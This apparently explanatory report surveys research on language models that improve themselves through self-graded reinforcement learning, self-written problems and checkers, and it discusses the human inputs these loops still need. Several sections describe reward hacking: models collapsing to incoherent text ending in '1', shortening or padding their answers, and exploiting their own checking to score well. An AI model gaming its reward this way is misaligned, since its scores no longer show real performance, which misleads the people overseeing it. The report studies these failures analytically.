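Better memory management may delay the levelling off. *Memory as Belief* (2026) describes an agent that learns to estimate how useful each memory will be. Its lead over an agent without memory generally grew as it worked through a series of tasks, though differences in difficulty between early and late tasks may partly explain this. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second agent revised the memory after studying failed training tasks. One round of revision improved results on 86 held-out tasks, and another improved them further. Two rounds are too few to tell whether such gains would continue.

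These agents also still depended on people to supply tasks and ways of checking success. Another reason to audit what they store is that accumulated experience can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments", and proposes that they also learn to manage their memory better. Their improvement could then become recursive, because each improvement in managing memory would help the agent learn more from its next tasks. If the method of storing and retrieving memories is fixed, an agent is more likely to improve quickly on a familiar range of tasks and then plateau. It may improve again if it meets new kinds of task.

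## Can a model train itself on answers it has graded itself?

An agent that learns from saved attempts keeps the same model weights, and in most experiments human-written software checks whether it succeeded. A more ambitious loop changes the weights without using known answers. The model answers each problem many times, scores its own answers and trains on the scores by reinforcement learning. The 2022 experiment with PaLM ran one round of a similar loop, using fine-tuning. Researchers have since run such loops for hundreds of steps. Accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes as fast as when answers are graded against the correct ones. In long runs on large sets of problems, accuracy has usually collapsed while the model's own score stayed high or kept rising.

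### One step of Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a simple version called Self-Rewarded Training. Each step works as follows:

1. The loop draws 16 problems, and the model writes 32 solutions to each.
2. A program extracts the final answer from every solution and finds the most common answer to each problem.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
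4. The training algorithm updates the weights once.

The update subtracts the average reward of the other 31 solutions from each solution's reward. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 9. Each of those 20 gets 1 − 19/31, or about +0.39, and each of the other 12 gets 0 − 20/31, or about −0.65. A positive number makes the whole solution, including its reasoning, more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. The calculation is the same whether or not 9 is correct. If all 32 solutions agree, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

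The next step collects new votes from the updated model. In principle, a better model then produces better labels, which a self-improvement loop needs.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, and measured accuracy on three held-out competitions. Self-rewarded training did about as well as training on the true answers, both with 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and with 919 from past AIME exams. The model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its level before training.

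The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems and is harder. The self-rewarded model at first kept pace with the model trained on true answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final score, then fell while the other model continued to improve. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came between a third and just over half of the way through the first pass. Repetition therefore can't explain the decline.

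By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. This earns a perfect reward, as does always answering 0 in the earlier example. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without accomplishing the intended task. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

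### Keeping the gains

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their correct answers, and kept the version of the model that did best on them. This worked because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. But it brings back two human inputs, correct answers and the choice of when to stop. The loop's own reward can't replace them, because it jumps just as real accuracy starts to fall.

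Another remedy is to collect all the votes once, from the untrained model, and use them as fixed labels. Answering 1 to everything then earns little reward, because the labels differ from problem to problem. Training stayed stable and did about as well as the original method at its best. This is a problem for the self-improvement argument, because if labels from the original model work as well as labels from the improved one, the improvement adds nothing to later training.

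The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified without an answer key as those on which the model's answers agree most. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes, and it reached about the same level as it did when training with true answers on all of DAPO. But the model's answers to these problems soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left it little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still end in collapse.

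### Training on the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed almost the same method at about the same time in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The model trains on the test questions, without their answers, and then takes the test. It writes 64 solutions per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

| Accuracy (%), before → after | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
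| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The first three tests are maths and the fourth is graduate-level science. The maths gains are large, but the model was tested on the same questions it trained on. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and tested it on the others, it improved on those too, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. People still supplied the questions and set the number of passes, from 10 for MATH-500 to 80 for AIME.

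Self-training can also raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that a majority vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% before TTRL, while single answers scored 68.1% afterward. (The paper lists the test as AIME 2024, but the scores match Zuo and colleagues' results for AMC.) If the model had only learned to match its original votes, it would have stayed near 50.8%. Its later votes must have been better than its first ones, which is possible because training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others.

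Studies disagree about how close this comes to training on true answers. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL comes close. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap with Qwen2.5-7B, whose average on the three maths tests rose from 33.2% to 51.6% when it was trained on votes and to 78.7% when it was trained on true answers. A model trained on the true answers to its own test can memorise them, so 78.7% is probably too high a standard. But the paper's training record suggests that training on votes does have a limit. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with votes than with true answers, and accuracy stopped improving once agreement reached its maximum, at around step 125. Giving less weight to questions with few distinct answers, and using the model's confidence to improve the votes, raised the average by only about 2 points.

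### Why a bigger vote doesn't help

A vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model favours a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two errors mathematically. For a problem with two possible answers, if the model is correct with probability ρ on each try, the chance that a vote of m answers misses the model's favourite is at most

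exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ at 0.4 and 200 answers, this is about 2%, so the vote picks the wrong answer at least 98% of the time. A larger sample makes a wrong pick even more likely.

The model's own answers generally can't reveal this kind of error, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting the majority answer only when the vote is decisive, which removes many unlucky samples but keeps the confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues also designed their training method to reduce only the harm from unlucky samples. The method matched or beat the best existing vote-based method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

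Using several different models might help with confident mistakes, since the models may not all make the same ones. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba answer each question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference for training all three. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on average, depending on the benchmark, and the gains levelled off with repeated passes.

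### Rewarding confidence

Another family of self-generated rewards scores how confident the model was while it wrote, so it doesn't need answers that a program can match. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares four of these rewards with majority voting by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems.

| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
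| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from an even spread over all possible next fragments | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Very short answers |
| Entropy (two versions) | Low average uncertainty per fragment | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the last two failures. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. If each fragment has a probability of 0.9, a 10-fragment response scores 0.35 and a 100-fragment response scores 0.00003, so the model learns to skip its reasoning. The entropy rewards take an average instead, which removes the penalty for length. But a model can raise the average by adding text that is very easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just written.

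The paper's theorem about majority votes, mentioned earlier, starts from a formula for how fast a model becomes certain of its favourite answer. Suppose each round maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its previous version. If a share p of the model's responses give the majority answer, the ideal update changes that share to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

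With β = 1, a share of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step moves the share only part of the way, so it approaches 100% more slowly.

Growing certainty doesn't fully explain the collapse. The theorem assumes that the model's most common answer to each problem stays the same. If it did, the model would end up with the accuracy of its original majority votes, which is normally higher than that of its single answers. But to end up answering 1 to everything, the model has to change its most common answer on most problems. The collapse seems to come from an interaction between problems, since one change in the model's behaviour can raise the reward on all of them at once.

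Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with true answers on three competition tests, then performance declined. The researchers varied four training settings for each of the five rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting point delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Voting over more answers per problem made the collapse happen sooner. Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the whole pass through the problems.

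The paper calls this rise and fall universal, which is slightly too strong. Under some settings, self-certainty stayed stable but barely improved the model.

### Small problem sets and self-checking

Collapse depends heavily on how many problems the loop uses. In the same study, training for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, but training on 512 or more consistently did. One experiment used 32 problems chosen so that the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more certain of these wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition tests still rose.

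The researchers suggest that on a small set of problems, the model can reach full agreement by adjusting its answers to just those problems, leaving its general behaviour mostly intact. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. This would also explain why TTRL is fairly safe, since AIME 2024 has just 30 questions. But a loop meant to run indefinitely would need a steady supply of new problems, and these rewards collapse under that condition.

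A different kind of self-grading worked better. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 4 and 2. Two small Qwen models wrote solutions and then checked them by following written instructions, such as "each number must appear exactly once". The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the models began to exploit mistakes in their own checking. It then recovered, and accuracy on new puzzles kept rising. Rewarding confidence instead gave much worse results.

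The paper groups this method with "external" rewards because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right. Under this report's definition, however, the reward is self-generated, because the model did the checking. The method also depended on people to write good checking instructions. The untrained 1.7-billion-weight model improved with only one of two sets of instructions, while a version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, because checking a solution takes only a few steps of arithmetic.

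### Which models benefit?

Most of these successes involve Qwen models and maths problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen with Meta's Llama models on maths, science and problems about graphs and grids. With majority-vote rewards and 1,024 training problems, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved. A general-purpose one, Qwen2.5-3B, gained for a while on science but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting.

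These runs still relied partly on true answers. Before training, Rahman and colleagues used the answer key to remove problems that the model solved in all or none of 16 tries.

Rahman and colleagues' results look inconsistent with TTRL's gains on Llama. This is probably because Zuo and colleagues trained and tested on the same small sets of questions, while Rahman and colleagues trained for longer on other problems. The Llama gains may come more from practice on particular questions than from better reasoning.

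Wrong labels also harmed Llama more than Qwen. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama's results worsened at 50%. In the judgement of a separate model, Llama often reached correct maths answers through steps that didn't support them. If a model gets answers right for the wrong reasons, rewarding those solutions teaches it little that it can use elsewhere.

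The researchers fixed this by first training a base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, including on science questions, but it didn't when they fine-tuned on the final solutions without the reasoning. They had used an answer key to keep only solutions with correct final answers, so the majority-vote training still depended on one, even though it didn't use one itself.

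### Do random rewards work too?

If only certain Qwen models improve, the cause may be something about those models rather than the information in the votes. In the best-known evidence for this, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on true answers. Llama and OLMo2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

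There are three main explanations:

- **Existing habits.** The training algorithm limits how much each step can change the model ("clipping"). This limit may favour responses that were already common, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style like computer code, even when the reward is noise.
- **Memorised tests.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers.
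- **Unused ability.** Almost any training may bring out skills that a strong model has but doesn't normally show.

Memorisation probably accounts for some of the gains on older tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training problems don't appear in Qwen's listed training data, but a model can have memorised a test without having seen those problems.

There is also good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model on sequences of random text fragments, with an instruction to solve a maths problem and rewards decided by coin toss. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompts contained no maths problems, so the models can't have learned any maths from them and must have become more likely to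 use what they already knew.

Given these results, a gain from self-grading is hard to interpret without a comparison run that uses random rewards. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The difference between these gains doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because the two experiments used different set-ups. Newly generated problems and a different family of models give a cleaner test.

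### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, which used Google's Gemma 3 models and Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. A program generates the puzzles, each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

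The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The loop labelled a solution right or wrong if a large enough share of the judgements agreed, and discarded it otherwise. Training then made solutions labelled right more likely relative to those labelled wrong. In a version with revision, the model tried again after rejecting a solution, and the loop paired the rejected attempt with the first accepted one.

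| Accuracy (%) | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, before training | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, self-graded | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| One round, self-graded with revision | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| One round, true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Two rounds, self-graded | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Two rounds, true answers | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
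| **Gemma 3 12B**, before training | 77.7 | 51.9 | 24.4 | 47.5 |
| One round, self-graded with revision | 84.8 | 58.7 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| One round, true answers | 86.8 | 60.3 | 27.0 | 53.6 |

The first round used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five. Qi and colleagues describe a gap of 8 to 13 points between self-grading and true answers for the 4-billion-weight model, but they compare every self-graded result with the 53.3% reached after two rounds with true answers. When the number of rounds is equal, the gap is 4 to 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

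Training on self-graded answers worked even though the model graded very poorly. In a sample of 100 solutions, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 incorrect ones, hardly better than chance. This fits the theory that wrong labels do limited harm when their effects point in different directions.

**Model size** matters, but in a less simple way than the 12B result suggests. That model scored 52.8% with self-grading and revision and 53.6% with true answers, a difference within the margin of error. It also started at 47.5%, so even true answers added only 6 points. A fairer measure is the share of the gain from one round of true answers that self-grading achieved:

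| | Accuracy before training | Share of the gain, self-grading | Share of the gain, with revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 62% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 59% | 87% |

The 7B model did much worse than the 4B one, so a model's existing skill at the task may matter more than its size. Going from 4B to 12B improved only the version with revision, perhaps because the larger model is better at fixing a solution it has rejected. These figures also slightly overstate how well self-grading works, because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting a label, and the Gemma figures for plain self-grading use the one with the best test score. With any of the other three, the 1B model did worse after training than before.

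Larger models aren't always safer with self-generated rewards. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a 1.7B Qwen model lasted considerably longer than a 4B one before collapsing under majority voting, and a 3B model based on Llama outlasted the 8B version. Qi and colleagues trained for at most three rounds on fixed sets of labels, which gave the models less opportunity to exploit the reward.

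**Transfer to harder puzzles** was limited. After one self-graded round on puzzles with two or three people, the 4B model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. Guessing would solve fewer than 2% of these. Two more rounds on the easy puzzles raised accuracy only to 19.7%, while a second round using true answers for the harder puzzles instead raised it to about 30%. After this combination, the model's overall score was 53.3%, the same as when both rounds used true answers. People might therefore need to supply answers only for the harder problems, though these answers are usually more difficult to obtain.

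Even the transfer seems to be mostly sharpening, since self-grading raised accuracy on one try but left pass@32 largely unchanged. The gains were smaller still when Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and open-ended science questions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its GSM8K score didn't improve. Many of these prompts have no answer that a program can check, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had graded its work badly or had practised on the wrong kind of problem.

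## What changes when a machine checks the answers?

An outside checker can distinguish a confident mistake from a correct answer, which a model grading its own work can't do. The checker can be as simple as a program that compares a number with an answer key. Such a program can grade millions of attempts, and its standard stays the same however much the model changes.

### Learning to reason from checked answers

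The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). STaR had started from human-written worked solutions. DeepSeek took a model that had only been through general pretraining and applied reinforcement learning without showing it any examples of how to reason. Training this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, repeated three steps:

1. The loop drew 32 problems, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. A short template told it to reason first and then answer.
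2. A program compared maths answers with the known ones and ran code on prepared tests. It also checked the layout of the response, but nothing graded the reasoning.
3. Training made an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for its problem, and less likely if it scored below.

The size of the push for attempt i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Layout aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a correct attempt has a larger effect when it is rare.

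The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the program graded about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. The model reasoned at much greater length and began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek had not rewarded these habits directly. They presumably spread because attempts that contained them were more often correct. But part of the gain followed a human decision. Around step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

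A checker rewards only the qualities it measures. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It also avoided using learned judges to score reasoning, because models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

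R1-Zero was trained without human demonstrations, but people still supplied the problems, answers and checking rules, chose the length of the run, and read the output closely enough to notice that it mixed languages.

The model must also produce some correct answers for the checker to accept. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-weight Qwen model attempt about 8,300 medical exam questions ten times each. It failed every attempt on more than 500 of them, and most of the usable training examples came from easy questions. Zhong and colleagues recovered some harder questions by cutting off failed attempts at the point where they had mentioned the right answer. This doesn't help if the model never reaches the answer. As a model improves, more of the problems in any fixed set will be either too easy or still out of reach, so a long-running loop needs new problems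 of the right difficulty.

### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write the problems as well. Each problem is built from a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. A simple one might look like this:

```
program:  add up the digits of x
input:    47
output:   11
```

Hiding the output, the input or the program gives three kinds of task. The model can predict the output from the program and the input. It can look for an input that produces the output, and any such input is correct, so 29 is as good an answer as 47. It can also write the program from a description and several input-output pairs, with further pairs held back to test it.

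The loop works as follows:

1. The model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program. The loop rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the answer key.
3. The same model tries to solve the problem, and Python checks the result.
4. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for setting useful problems.

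If the model solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems the model solves only occasionally.

| Average score (%) | Coding | Maths | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
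| after training on 57,000 curated problems (ORZ) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model, which started from the coding version of Qwen, beat every comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The strongest of those was ORZ, and Absolute Zero scored slightly lower than ORZ when both started from the same model. It is still impressive that that version of Absolute Zero gained 11 points in maths by practising only on code.

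Training lasted 500 steps. On tasks like those they practised, the model with 3 billion weights levelled off after about 200 steps, while the models with 7 and 14 billion kept improving. The problems became more complex and varied, although the reward measured only difficulty. The instruction to make each problem different from earlier ones probably helped.

Learning to set better problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B model only to solve problems, it still reached 45.4% and kept about four-fifths of the full gain. Most of the improvement came from practice on checked problems, and there is little evidence here that the loop gets better at improving itself.

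Others have extended the approach beyond code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that a search agent trained on questions it generated itself matched or beat strong agents trained with human supervision. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model trained on generated visual problems was still improving in its fifth round.

### The same idea with a vote as the checker

Python can't say whether the answer to a word problem is right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, kept the self-written problems but replaced the executor with a majority vote. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

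1. The Solver stays frozen while the Challenger trains to write problems that split the Solver's answers.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The loop keeps a problem if between three and seven answers agree with the most common one, which becomes the label.
3. The Solver trains on these labels.

If a share p of the Solver's answers match the most common answer, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for writing problems similar to others in the same batch. This reward differs from Absolute Zero's in an important way:

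| Share of answers that are correct (Absolute Zero) or match the majority (R-Zero) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for the problem, Absolute Zero | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward for the problem, R-Zero | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answers, so they are as reliable for hard problems as for easy ones. By contrast, R-Zero's Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers disagree with the label, so its training favors problems whose labels are doubtful.

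Huang and colleagues tracked results over four rounds for three sizes of Qwen3 model. They estimated the labels' accuracy by having Google's Gemini answer a sample of the problems.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths score, 0.6B model | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Maths score, 1.7B model | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Maths score, 4B model | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
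| Correct labels, 4B model (%) | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

The 4B model gained 6.5 points over three rounds, 5.5 of them in the first, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Its problems became harder while their labels became less accurate. Measured label accuracy was higher when OpenAI's GPT-4o judged a different sample, at 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds, but the decline was similar.

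Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the later losses, because the smallest model peaked when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. The smallest model's results support this argument less than they seem to, since it lost only 0.2 points in the second round and dropped clearly only in the third, when about half of its labels were wrong. Still, the 4B model's gains in the third round fit the earlier finding that wrong labels do limited harm if their errors aren't biased in the same direction.

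The loop depended on rules that protected the quality and variety of its problems. Without the repetition penalty, the 4B model's maths score was 3.3 points lower. Without the agreement filter, its average on general reasoning tests was 26.7%, compared with 31.2% for the full method and 26.3% before training. Using one set of weights for both roles also hurt performance, which peaked in the first round. By round three, only a third of that version's labels were correct. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets its answers by running Python code.

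A weaker checker doesn't always give worse results in the short run. In tests by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in maths by about 3 points on the 4B model and 1 point on an 8B model, possibly because it trains on maths directly. Three rounds of R-Zero also brought the 4B model to about the 49.0% it scored after training on human-labelled problems alone. Running R-Zero first and then training on those problems raised the score to 51.3%. R-Zero works well as a way to get more from human data, but the evidence that it can run for long without such data is much weaker.

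### Does the training add ability?

These scores all measure accuracy on single attempts, or an average over them, so they can't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with checked answers, allowing up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. By this measure, even training with a reliable checker is mostly sharpening, and it loses some rare solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

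One objection is that pass@k rewards luck when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the original models had usually produced at least one with sound reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning more widely. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME even with many attempts.

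Another objection is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of maths, code, science and logic problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains in pass@k were smallest on tasks where the original was already strong, which may be why studies of maths alone tend to find such small gains.

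However, a model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. No practical number of samples can therefore show whether a skill is new or was already present but very rarely used.

The distinction may also matter less for self-improvement than it seems. Suppose a problem needs three steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem once in 1,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem 73% of the time. This is sharpening, because the model could already do every step, but it now usually finds a solution that it almost never found before. A loop could make a good deal of progress this way, provided the model doesn't lose other rare steps that later problems need.

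The 2026 experiments described earlier had mixed results. With enough attempts, the original text-transformation model outscored the trained one, but the majority answers of Wilson and colleagues' model became correct on some hard problems. Yue and colleagues' finding is best read as a description of typical training runs, mostly in maths and code, not as proof that reinforcement learning can never add ability.

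### Self-play with a proof checker

Formal mathematics has the strictest checker available. The model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows explicit rules. Unless that program has a bug, it can't accept an invalid proof, however persuasive the proof looks.

Machine checking makes self-play possible without an answer key. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma trained one model in two roles. A conjecturer writes new statements related to known theorems, and a prover tries to prove them. The conjecturer is rewarded for statements that the prover can prove only occasionally. The model eventually proved more than a quarter of a large collection of formal statements, about twice the previous best result from repeated training on the collection itself. A fixed collection stops being useful once the remaining statements are too hard for the model to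 prove, but a conjecturer can supply statements of intermediate difficulty.

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, report that researchers now have a theoretical framework for how provers and conjecturers improve together, and can use verifiers to help generate hard maths problems. They write that such self-play can "iterate indefinitely without accepting a false improvement". This is true of the proofs, but the loop can still stall, because a proof checker such as Lean will certify endless trivial variations on one theorem. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement expresses the problem that someone meant to pose. The loop therefore needs some other way to ensure that its problems are worth solving.

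### A ranking of checkers

Chen and colleagues arrange checkers in order of reliability:

| Checker | What it offers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checkers and similar formal tools | They accept only valid results | Someone must state the problem formally |
| Running code and tests | They show what a program actually does | Wrong programs can pass, and models eventually learn to game a fixed test |
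| Learned judges | They can score almost any text | They are limited by their own ability, and models can exploit them |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | It costs almost nothing | It is the easiest to exploit |

Checkers become less reliable from top to bottom, but they cover a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law".

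Absolute Zero and R-Zero fit the pattern in one respect: Absolute Zero, which uses an executor, kept improving for longer. The comparison is loose, though, because the two used different models, problems and lengths of training. The pattern could also have other causes. Maths and code have good checkers, but they also have plenty of training data and clear benchmarks, which make progress easier to achieve and to demonstrate. A proper test would vary the checker while keeping the model and the problems the same. The experiments that compared majority votes with true answers did this, and the true answers mostly gave better results in long runs.

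Training can also become unstable and damage a model even when every reward is correct. The survey describes a study of reinforcement learning for code in which pass@1 rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward depended on a real test. Standard methods for limiting how far the weights move did not prevent the collapse.

Another study in the survey argues that self-play needs both a reward tied to something real and control over which problems enter the training data. It found that self-play collapses by default when either is missing. Even with a sound reward, the model that writes the problems can settle on a narrow type of problem that scores well, leaving the solver with little new to learn.

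### What people still supply

The three main systems replace different human inputs:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | People supplied keys and tests | Python computes them | The Solver votes |
| Problems | People chose them | The model writes them, within three types that people designed | The Challenger writes them, from a prompt that asks for competition maths |
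| Checker | People wrote the rules | People chose Python and the safety checks | People chose the voting rule and the filter |
| When to stop | People decided | People decided | People decided |
| Audit of behaviour | People noticed mixed languages | People noticed worrying statements | People tested the labels, with help from other models |

Choosing when to stop matters most for R-Zero, because its own votes can't show that the fourth round made the model worse. Huang and colleagues knew only because they tested it on benchmarks with human-written answers.

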